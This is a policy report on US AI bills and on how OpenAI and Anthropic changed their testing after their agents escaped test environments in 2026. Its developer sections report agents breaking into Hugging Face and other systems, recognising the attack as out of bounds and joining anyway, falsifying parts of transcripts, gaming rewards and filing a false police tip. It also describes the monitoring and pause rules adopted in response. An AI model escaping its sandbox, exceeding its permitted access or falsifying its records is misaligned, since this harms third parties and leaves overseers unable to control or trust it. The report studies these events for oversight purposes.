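On 4 June Obernolte and Trahan published a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state rules on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By mid-June the draft had opponents in industry, civil society and organised labour, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

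The FRONTIER Act replaced the three-year ban with a permanent but narrower one. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers about risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. They could still protect children, regulate how people use AI and set rules for their own purchases. State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal incident reports and sue companies that failed to file them. The word "new" leaves it unclear whether California could keep enforcing SB 53, which is already in force.

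Supporters of a national rule want developers to face one set of requirements. Representative Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, said in a statement from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte that the bill offered clear and uniform standards instead of a "fifty-state patchwork". This argument is weaker for incident reports than for AI law in general, because the three state laws already share a definition of a critical safety incident, and the main difference a developer would notice is the deadline.

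Opponents fear that Congress will replace state protections with a weak federal law. States have also been quicker to revise their rules. California lawmakers introduced new bills in December, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act could have stopped the state from enforcing one that expanded incident reporting.

Many lawmakers on both sides accept letting federal rules override state ones to some extent, but they disagree about whether federal rules should be a floor, which states could exceed, or a ceiling, which they could not. Lieu is willing to let federal rules displace state ones but said in November that he would reject a ceiling. He was also drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure that would set a federal floor.

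On 19 November Trahan moved towards Lieu's position. Her office published a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act that would keep state laws offering more protection and override weaker ones. By the end of November the full text had not appeared, so it was unclear whether her Republican partners had agreed to the change.

Under a floor, someone would also have to judge which laws are weaker. New York's law has the same deadline as the FRONTIER Act but defines loss of control more narrowly, because it requires an injury. A court might have to compare the two laws clause by clause.

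### Which actions the disclosures caused

An action that follows an incident may have had other causes. The incident is more likely to have influenced the action if the action wasn't already due or drafted, if its text or sponsors cite the incident, or if it changed after the incident.

By these tests, the disclosures did not cause the White House framework for testing models. President Trump's order of 2 June set a deadline of 1 August for the framework, which is dated 31 July. *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* (Coleman, 2026) reports that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were reviewing a draft in late July. Officials could have made late changes because of the Hugging Face breach, but the text is secret, so nobody outside the process can check.

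It is less clear whether the Kill Switch Act was a response to the disclosures. Lieu introduced it two days after OpenAI's admission and presented it as an answer to a model that had "gone rogue and escaped its guardrails". But the draft on his website is stamped 13 July, three days before even Hugging Face disclosed the breach. The introduced version also kept the exclusion for structured testing, which the sponsors would probably have changed first if they had rewritten the bill in response to the breach. The disclosure drew attention to the bill and may have led Lieu to introduce it earlier, though the House's usual summer break in late July was another reason to introduce it that week.

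The main ideas of the FRONTIER Act also predate the disclosures. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), written for the June draft, already described plans for incident reports and outside audits. *A view from DC*, a column from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, said it was probably no coincidence that the draft came soon after the Illinois legislature passed SB 315 and in the same week as Trump's order. The file name of a summary of the July bill includes 21 July, the day of OpenAI's admission, so the drafting was almost finished by then. The clause that limits how officials can restrict models fits the June dispute over Anthropic better than the July break-ins, although the sponsors may have had both in mind.

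The disclosures caused the briefing of Kratsios and the 10 August letters, since neither would have had a subject without them. They also prompted the Super Intelligence Force's 9 October statement, which came the day Anthropic briefed the task force.

The October guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA on "control incidents" probably also resulted from the disclosures. The testing section of Trump's June order did not call for guidance on agents that break their limits, and the agencies' advice on containment matches what happened in July.

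| Action | Due or drafted before 16 July? | Does its text or a sponsor cite an incident? | Did it change afterwards? | Likely effect of the disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House testing framework, 31 July | Yes, due by 1 August | Text is secret | Unknown | Little or none |
| AI Kill Switch Act, 23 July | Yes, draft of 13 July | Lieu does; the text does not | The testing exclusion stayed | Attention, perhaps timing |
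| FRONTIER Act, 23 July | Yes, draft of 4 June | The text does not | Yes, a federal floor proposed in November | Attention, perhaps timing |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Yes, text of 23 June | The text does not | Unknown | None on the June text |
| Warner's plan for NSA testing | Before 21 July; exact date unclear | Warner does | Unknown | A new argument for it |
| Letters to OpenAI and Anthropic, 10 August | No | Yes | Not applicable | Direct cause |
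| Super Intelligence Force statement, 9 October | No | Yes | Not applicable | Direct cause |

The disclosures therefore clearly affected what politicians said and asked, but had less effect on the content of their bills. They may still affect whether Congress passes one, since a bill that had received little attention has a better chance after an event that makes its subject easy to explain. A vote on a bill would be stronger evidence of this than its introduction.

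### Why letters and bills came before binding rules

Members of Congress can sign letters and introduce bills on their own, but to become law, a bill has to pass committees and both chambers, then get the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. President Trump's criticism in August gave the bills' supporters little reason to expect his help, and the dispute over state laws divided people who otherwise wanted federal rules.

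New rules would take even longer. If the Kill Switch Act became law on 15 December 2026, CISA's rules would be due on 15 March 2027. If the FRONTIER Act became law the same day, the Commerce Department would have until mid-June 2027 to set up its reporting system, and the first audits would come about a year after enactment. Agencies also miss deadlines, as CISA did with its reporting rule for critical infrastructure.

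In June, the government acted against Anthropic within a day because the Commerce Department believed it already had the authority to do so. After the July incidents, no federal agency had comparable authority to demand reports on escaped models. Officials could brief the president's staff or urge companies to cooperate, but they could not by themselves require companies to report.

### The case for restraint

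Cairncross argued that AI rules would be out of date within days. The Kill Switch Act partly supports this. Its definition of an incident probably seemed sensible on 13 July, but ten days later it was doubtful that the definition covered the best-known incident of the year. The bill would require CISA to update the definitions of companies and systems every year, but not the definition of an incident.

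Lawmakers also had incomplete facts when they introduced their bills. OpenAI did not publish its technical report until late August, and in September Anthropic withdrew its earlier claim that its incidents were mainly operational failures. A law based on the July accounts might have focused on faulty test environments and neglected the models' own behaviour.

Restrictions on models can also hurt defenders. When Hugging Face tried to trace the attack, safeguards prevented it from using American models, so it used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. Junade Ali, a cybersecurity expert, told the Washington Examiner that this was "deeply concerning". His concern is a good reason to be careful about rules that tighten safeguards, but it does not apply to a reporting requirement, which would not have limited what Hugging Face could do.

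Cairncross's network also depends on companies telling the government about incidents. In July the administration could monitor the Hugging Face breach because OpenAI had disclosed it. By October the administration, like the bills' sponsors, wanted companies to report incidents promptly, but it still had no law that let it require them to do so.

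## What developers changed after their own incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic changed how they trained and tested their models while bills on frontier AI were pending in Congress. OpenAI paused part of its training and extended its monitoring to internal tests. Anthropic suspended its cybersecurity tests, added safeguards and later delayed training its next model. Both companies had reasons to act besides the incidents, and outsiders have checked few of the changes.

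### OpenAI's pause and new rules

OpenAI began stopping the cybersecurity tests on 19 July, the day an alert exposed the agents' activity. It then deactivated the internal model that had driven most of the Hugging Face breach. It also paused its most capable models in research systems wherever they could run code or reach the internet, and decided case by case which work could resume.

OpenAI announced a broader change on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and remained so on 26 August, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Smaller training runs and work on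 customer products continued. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety concerns.

Before July, OpenAI monitored many of its most advanced training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not the tests that led to the breach. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during reinforcement learning or a test. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

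OpenAI also wrote clearer rules on who must respond to a warning, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is a false alarm, and the company expects them to pause the activity if they can't. If this rule had been in place on 27 June, and OpenAI's system had rated that day's alert as that severe, the on-call staff who let a test continue would have needed evidence that nothing was wrong.

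### The review by METR and Redwood Research

OpenAI let outsiders investigate the breach while its own investigation was under way. Two METR employees and Redwood Research's chief scientist worked unpaid at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents had sent one another over 70,000 messages and files. It also reports that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, though only on a small scale.

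The investigators' report is 91 pages long and OpenAI's is 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on both reports, complains that OpenAI's quotes almost none of the models' written reasoning, which the investigators quoted at length. That reasoning matters because it shows that many agents recognised the attack as out of bounds and joined anyway.

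The review is much weaker evidence about OpenAI's remedies because they were outside its agreed scope. The investigators did not see the company's report before publication or confirm its claims. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the review, but Wijk and colleagues wrote that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted a redaction in the text. Readers can therefore be fairly confident about what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, the week the investigators mainly studied, but must rely on OpenAI's own claim that its new safeguards work.

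### Anthropic's new safeguards

Before July, Anthropic relied mainly on the configuration of each test environment to keep a model off the internet, and generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. By 31 August, it had resumed the cybersecurity tests it stopped on 23 July. It had added stronger isolation for high-risk tests and live monitoring that can block an action, end the task and alert a person. Anthropic had also paused its riskier reinforcement learning exercises for several weeks, and most were running again by that date.

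The July intrusions had happened in tests built by an outside company, so Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow new rules. Testers should:

- check before each test that the environment is sealed
- confirm that the task can be solved
- tell the model which systems it may and may not access
- monitor the run as it happens

OpenAI's experience supports the rule about solvable tasks. A model that cannot finish its task legitimately has more incentive to look for a way around it. The test behind the Hugging Face breach had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board.

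In the September assessment in which it withdrew its first explanation of the incidents, Anthropic promised to regularly publish findings about its models' behaviour, with criteria for what it reports and when. The company added tests for the behaviour it had missed and ran them on newer models. In a simulated version of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time.

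This improvement may not be a result of the incidents. Anthropic found no single root cause for the worst behaviour. It suspected that updated training exercises had helped, and it had been repairing those exercises since the spring. It also had doubts about how well simulation results predict behaviour on the real internet.

Anthropic agreed to a longer outside review than OpenAI had. METR was to have eight weeks, which could be extended, and access to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees could share confidential information with the investigators.

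In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after its models had submitted forms on real websites. It announced the change in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The July suspension had covered only cybersecurity tests, not ordinary tasks like the one that led to the false police tip.

Neither Meta nor Google is known to have published an account of its practices before and after its incident, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. Google says it contacted the companies that its model broke into, but that does not change how it tests its models. Both developers may have benefited from Anthropic's rules if Irregular applied the same precautions to tests it built for other developers.

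### The delay to Anthropic's next model

On 30 November, months after Anthropic's incidents, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. This looks like the most expensive of Anthropic's changes. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety-related work.

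Amodei wrote that the November delay "was not due to any safety or security incidents", as quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). But in September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) had given two reasons for slowing AI development in general: how fast AI was advancing and, according to Ball's *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026), OpenAI's Hugging Face breach. These statements are compatible. The breach had helped persuade Amodei that the whole industry should slow down, but the November delay may not have been triggered by any incident.

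The six-week delay may have had little effect on safety, though it was long for a company whose American competitors are rarely more than a few months ahead or behind. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued, so delaying one training run did not set back all its work by six weeks. The group favours a much longer pause, and its estimate depends on a model of AI progress that others may reject. Even so, the length of a delay is a poor measure of how much extra time it gives safety researchers.

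### Telling the causes apart

A developer might change its practices because of the incident itself, because the public found out, because officials demanded it, or because it had already planned to. The table shows the evidence for each explanation. An entry of "None known" does not rule out a private request or an unpublished plan.

| Change | The incident itself | Publicity | Government demand | Earlier plans |
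|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops the cybersecurity tests, from 19 July | Yes, on the day of the alert | Unlikely, since the public did not yet know of OpenAI's role | None known | None known |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning, announced 18 August | Yes, one of two stated causes | Possible | None known | Yes, its safety policy called for a pause at a certain level of hacking ability |
| OpenAI extends monitoring to internal tests | Yes, the tests behind the breach had lacked it | Possible | None known | Partly, an expansion of existing monitoring |
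| Anthropic stops its cybersecurity tests, 23 July | Yes, on the day it found suspicious transcripts | Yes, OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search | None known | None known |
| Anthropic strengthens its general security | Partly | Possible | None known | Yes, most of this work came before July |
| Anthropic suspends live internet access, October | Yes | Possible | Possible, since officials were involved by then | None known |
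| Anthropic delays pretraining, November | No, according to Anthropic | Possible | None known | Possible, since Amodei had argued for a slower pace in September |

The first measures came too early to be reactions to criticism of the companies' own incidents. OpenAI began stopping its tests two days before it admitted its role in the breach, and Anthropic stopped its own a week before disclosing anything. Expected criticism might still have influenced the companies, because both must have known that the news could come out.

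Anthropic's tests continued for months after the first intrusion because no one had noticed it. Anthropic stopped them only because of the search that OpenAI's disclosure had prompted. This is the best evidence that disclosure affects developers' behaviour, although it affected a different company from the one that made the disclosure.

The effect of publicity on OpenAI is harder to isolate. On 5 July, the company privately discovered that agents had taken over an internal service, and it resumed testing two days later. After agents broke into another company and the breach became public, OpenAI restricted its research for weeks. Publicity could explain the stronger response, but the second incident was also much worse because it affected another company. Only a severe incident that stayed secret, or a minor one that was widely publicized, would help distinguish the two explanations.

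OpenAI's August pause had another cause. The company had preliminary evidence that Astra, an upcoming model that played no part in the breach, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy. The policy committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level to add safeguards. Forlini reported that OpenAI called the new safeguards "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI might therefore have paused even without the breach, though perhaps later or with less attention to its test environments. It has since released Astra models to the public.

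No public evidence shows that officials ordered any of these changes. A White House official said OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Alabama's subpoena and the letters from House Democrats came after both companies had taken their first measures. The companies may still have wanted to avoid stricter rules or lawsuits. Company decisions and government influence are harder to separate in October, because Anthropic briefed the White House task force on the same day it published its account.

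Anthropic said that some of the measures in its August post preceded the July incidents. In February, it undid three days of training on Mythos Preview after noticing that the model was learning to game its rewards. In April, it froze changes to its reinforcement learning exercises for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of the exercises for repair. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work that spring. Counting every measure in the post would therefore greatly exaggerate the effect of disclosure.

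### Reasons to doubt a strong effect

OpenAI's record before the breach is the strongest reason to doubt that its changes will work. Staff saw the first warning signs in late May, but the company did not respond fully until the consequences were serious. Its new escalation rules address this failure, but their value depends on how staff apply them when stopping a run would be expensive.

Both companies also kept finding incidents after their first disclosures. Many of those incidents, including the false police tip and the edits to the German wiki, happened before the new safeguards were in place, so the later discoveries are weaker evidence against the safeguards than they seem. To judge whether the changes worked, an outsider would need to know how many incidents happened after September and how many tests the companies ran.

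Many of the changes OpenAI promised were also unfinished when it announced them. OpenAI wrote in its technical report of 26 August that it was still developing a tool to halt tests across all its research, a way to end tests automatically if staff did not respond, and a list of behaviour that must trigger escalation. It gave no completion dates. It also acknowledged that many of the alignment methods in its plan had been in development well before the incident.

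In its one direct estimate of the benefit, OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company made the estimate itself, after using what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring. A fairer test would use incidents that the monitoring's developers had never seen.

The people responsible for keeping such promises can leave. Several safety and ethics leaders had recently left OpenAI, including its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, nevertheless called the August pause a positive sign. She defines pacing as companies giving themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than waiting for a fixed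 period. By that measure, the pause's two-week length matters less than the evidence OpenAI required before it resumed, which the public has not seen.

### How accurate company self-reports are

Most of these accounts come from the companies, so their accuracy matters. The best check so far was on a different subject, how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. For that check, METR was able to compare Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data.

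Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its work significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version of the report. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

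At 1.97 times the old speed, a year's progress takes about 185 days, only about three days longer than at twice the speed, which is the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. According to Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, if AI automation plausibly explains the increase. Cotra works at METR and helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, but she did not work on METR's assessment of Anthropic. She thought the company had already crossed the threshold.

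METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the August report had understated the acceleration. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said in an amended share-offering document that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models, not on observations of current ones, so METR's review may not have caused the change.

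Anthropic's public statement was close to its private best estimate, and the evidence was open to several interpretations. But the company left out the uncertainty readers needed to judge how near it was to the threshold. An incident report can mislead in the same way if a developer gives its preferred explanation and omits the evidence against it. Anthropic's July account of what its models believed had a similar weakness, and outsiders had no private version to compare it with.

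Outside review only partly solves this problem. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public to trust METR's judgement in place of Anthropic's. METR at least had the right to tell readers that evidence was redacted and whether the redactions affected its conclusions.

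Self-reports can also contain unwelcome facts. Anthropic disclosed in August that it had missed a gap in one of its safeguards for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report. Anthropic then raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. The earlier estimate had been too low because the company did not know about the gap, and a reviewer who saw only the company's records might have missed it too. Amodei has acknowledged the broader problem with self-reports, writing that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

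Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access, which allowed METR to find the discrepancy. METR could not find a similar discrepancy at a developer that shares only its public report, so its findings do not show that Anthropic is less candid than other developers.

### Whether developers keep their published commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which predates the 2026 incidents, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight commitments the White House had obtained from 2023 onwards. They used a detailed scoring guide and counted only conduct the companies had publicly disclosed. The average score was slightly more than half the available points, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

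A developer that published nothing about how it protects its weights would score zero even if its security were excellent. The study therefore measures how far the public can confirm that companies kept their promises, and it cannot show whether promises made after an incident last longer than others.

OpenAI apparently kept a demanding commitment when it paused in August, since its safety policy required the pause. Whether a company has kept a commitment can depend heavily on the wording, as in the accusation that OpenAI broke its safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Companies can also change the commitment itself. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but Axios reported that it weakened this promise in February 2026. Nine months later, it delayed pretraining voluntarily. A study that compared Anthropic's conduct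 with its current policy would not count the original promise as broken.

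## What incident reporting has achieved in other industries

Companies in other industries have had to report failures for decades, so researchers can compare places and companies that have a reporting duty with those that don't. Nobody can yet do this for AI developers. Most of the measured effects are modest, and the largest came from publicity about violations that government inspectors had found.

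### Why counts of reports mislead

The number of incidents that reach officials depends on how many occur, how many the company detects and how many of those it reports:

observed reports = true incidents × share detected × share of detected incidents reported

Suppose developers have 40 incidents in a year, detect 25 percent of them and report half of those, so officials receive 5 reports. The next year, developers have 30 incidents, detect 50 percent and report 80 percent of the ones they detect, so officials receive 12. Reports have more than doubled, although incidents have fallen by a quarter. Conversely, if developers with 40 incidents cut their monitoring until they detected only 10 percent, and still reported half, officials would receive 2 reports instead of 5 and might think safety had improved.

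An independent check can reveal incidents that reporting systems miss. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services checked hospitals by starting from patients' experience instead of the hospitals' reports. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that investigators studied 770 Medicare patients discharged in October 2018 and found that 299 had suffered harm. They later surveyed 154 hospitals about 266 harmful events. The hospitals' incident reporting and surveillance systems had missed 49 percent of these events, and it was unclear whether they had captured another 16 percent.

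That leaves 94 events that the hospitals had definitely captured. State or federal rules required them to report 15 of these to outside authorities, but they reported only 5, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*. They voluntarily reported 7 of the other 79. In terms of the formula, hospitals captured about 35 percent of the 266 harmful events and reported about 13 percent of the captured ones, so external reports covered 12 events, or fewer than one in 20.

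Staff had not considered 46 percent of the missed events to be harm. A legal duty to report does little about this problem, which resembles OpenAI's failure to recognise its early warning signs. An earlier HHS OIG review, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, estimated that hospital reporting systems captured only 14 percent of harmful events and found that hospitals made few changes to policy or practice as a result of reports. The two reviews cannot show a trend, because the later one also counted other surveillance systems. Neither compared hospitals with and without a reporting duty.

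### Data-breach notification laws

State breach notification laws allow a better comparison because states adopted them at different times. California's took effect in 2003, and by 2018 every state had one. A typical law requires a company that loses personal data to tell the people affected. Lawmakers hoped that customers would protect themselves, for example by freezing their credit, and that companies would improve their security to avoid embarrassment.

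In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) compared changes in identity theft in states that had adopted a disclosure law with changes in states that had not. They used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from all 50 states in 16 half-year periods between 2002 and 2009 (800 observations). They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft by an average of 6.1 percent. In a draft, their estimate was 5.7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.7 to 9.8 percent.

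The result is less certain than the interval suggests. When the researchers measured thefts per 100,000 people instead of percentage changes, the fall was about 4 percent and only marginally significant. Stricter laws did no better than lenient ones. Also, only 26.5 percent of Secret Service identity theft cases with a known source originated with firms. If the laws affected only thefts that originated with firms, a 5.7 percent fall in all identity thefts would mean that the laws had prevented about a fifth of those thefts. That seems high, given that 44 percent of identity theft victims in one survey had ignored breach notification letters.

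In *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, Kesari (2024) used about two decades of the same complaints to examine which provisions affected identity theft rates. Kesari compared each state that adopted a provision with a weighted mix of other states whose rates had followed a similar path before the adoption.

| Provision | Estimated change in reported identity theft |
|---|---|
| Basic duty to notify customers | −5.6% |
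| Duty to notify a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Duty to notify credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Fixed time limit for notification | −9.3% |
| Customers' right to sue | −3.4% |
| Duty covers encrypted data stolen with its key | −11.5% |
| No exemption for breaches the company considers low-risk | +4.9% |

A duty to notify a regulator was associated with a larger fall in reported thefts than the basic duty to notify customers. One likely reason is that regulators have more expertise and resources to act on a notice than most customers do. The increase in the last row is harder to explain. Customers who receive many notices about harmless breaches may stop reading them. More notices might also prompt more complaints even if thefts don't increase, though Kesari found no strong evidence for this. The estimates have other weaknesses. They rely on only a few years of data from before the laws,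 victims report only a fraction of thefts, and the effects varied considerably between states.

Customers' own precautions, rather than changes at companies, could explain any fall in identity theft. Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?*, measured company behaviour directly. Websites usually reveal which version of server software they run, and older versions often contain known security flaws. Using archived records from 213,810 firms, Murciano-Goroff compared companies based in California with companies elsewhere, before and after California's law. The law led Californian firms to use software that was 1.8 to 2.8 percent newer, a difference of only days or weeks. The true effect may be somewhat larger, because the law also covered firms in other states with Californian customers. The study also measured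 only server software, which is one part of a company's security.

Other evidence is mixed. *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?* found that firms were more likely to increase their cybersecurity investment after breach notification laws passed. But Greenwood and Vaaler (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no fall in the number or size of breaches. They describe this as a precise estimate of no effect. However, notification laws also make public some breaches that companies would once have hidden. If true breaches fell by 20 percent while the share that became public rose by 25 percent, the number of publicly known breaches would not change.

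The laws may have had little effect on security because breaches often cost companies little. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) found no evidence that a US retailer's revenue fell after a large breach. Romanosky and colleagues cite the retailer TJX, which reported costs of $178 million from a breach of over 47 million customer records. A year after TJX disclosed the breach, its quarterly profit was up 47 percent.

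### Publicity about violations and pollution

Publicity had a much larger effect in workplace safety. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to a penalty above a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used this rule as a natural experiment. Where the cutoff was $40,000, a company fined $41,000 was probably much like one fined $39,000, but was more likely to appear in the local newspaper. OSHA had not announced the cutoff, so companies could not easily aim to stay below it.

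After OSHA issued a press release about violations at one workplace, later inspections found 73 percent fewer violations at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres. Serious injuries also fell. According to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, company lawyers told a former head of OSHA that their clients worried more about the press releases than about the fines.

Johnson's best-known figure, that one press release achieves as much as 210 inspections, is less reliable. In a 2017 draft of the paper, Johnson found the same 73 percent effect but conservatively put the number at "at least 40", so the conversion into inspections depends heavily on assumptions. The draft also shows that regional offices followed the rule loosely. Crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 25 to 30 percentage points, and Johnson left out two regions that appeared to ignore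 the rule. The analysis also excluded the 21 states that run their own safety programmes.

The effect also depended on who could use the information. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) notes that workplaces improved only in areas with strong unions. Workers there could probably use the bad publicity to demand safer conditions.

Public registers of pollution have a weaker record. After an explosion at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed hundreds of people living nearby, Congress required American factories to publish their toxic emissions every year, according to The Regulatory Review's *When does requiring companies to reveal their pollution affect their behavior?* Reported emissions then fell, but other environmental rules were also taking effect. *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* used plant-level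 data on oil refineries and concluded that people had overstated the register's effectiveness, and that ordinary limits on other pollutants had done more to reduce emissions. Any effect the register did have most likely came from state and local governments using the data. The study covers only refineries, so other factories may have responded differently.

A disclosure rule can produce a real fall in the published number without achieving its purpose. Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp found in *Information Disclosure Policy* that states reduced the total weight of chemicals released by publishing the toxics data for their own plants, but that this had little effect on health risks. A factory can lower its total by cutting a heavy but fairly harmless chemical while releasing just as much of a more dangerous one.

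Companies can also move a problem to where they do not have to report it. *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* compared power plants that had to report under a federal greenhouse gas programme with plants that did not. Reporting plants cut their carbon dioxide emission rates by 7 percent, but firms that owned both kinds of plant shifted emissions to those that did not report. Emission rates at these firms' plants below the 25,000-ton reporting threshold rose by 25 to 60 percent, according to the Niskanen Center's *Public disclosure affects emission rates at fossil fuel fired power plants*. Comparing reporting plants with other plants therefore overstates the benefit, because the programme made some of the other plants dirtier.

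### Securities rules on cyber incidents

The SEC's four-day disclosure rule for material cyber incidents took effect in December 2023. The law firm Debevoise (2025) found that 26 companies had filed under it by February 2025. In many of the early filings, companies said the incident had no material impact. Companies described a material impact for less than 10 percent of disclosed incidents, according to IT Brew's *SEC cyber rule brought more disclosures in first year* (2025).

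*SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that many filings moved to a voluntary category after the SEC asked companies in May 2024 to use the mandatory one only for material incidents. A later count by Debevoise, cited by ComplianceHub (2026), found 29 companies with mandatory filings and 50 with voluntary ones. The drop in new mandatory filings after the first year therefore does not mean that serious incidents became rarer.

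A doctoral thesis, *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosures and Capital Markets* (2026), found that the rule made disclosures timelier and more informative overall. First filings became shorter and less specific, but companies were more likely to add details later. This is good evidence that a deadline can change what investors learn and when. The thesis did not measure whether companies became more secure.

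### How confidential reporting works in aviation

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects voluntary reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others in aviation. It grew out of a missed warning in October 1974, when a United Airlines crew had an incident similar to the one that destroyed a TWA airliner near Washington two months later. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* says United shared the lesson only within the company. AOPA, an association of pilots and aircraft owners, says that United did report the incident, but that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said it did not know what to do with the information.

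The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975 but soon asked NASA, which cannot punish pilots, to handle the reports. The FAA recognised that its own enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. NASA processes a report in six steps:

1. The reporter describes the event on a form and sends it to NASA. To qualify for protection from penalties, the reporter must do this within 10 days of a violation, or of the date they learned or should have learned about it.
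2. Two analysts screen the report within five working days. They refer crimes to the Justice Department and accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, with copies to the FAA, and leave the names in these reports.
3. If the report describes a hazard that could endanger other flights, NASA removes identifying details and alerts an organisation that can fix it.
4. Analysts combine reports of the same event and select some for closer study. They may phone the reporter with questions.
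5. NASA returns the part of the form that carries the reporter's name, stamped with the date as proof of filing.
6. NASA puts the anonymous account in a public database and destroys the original.

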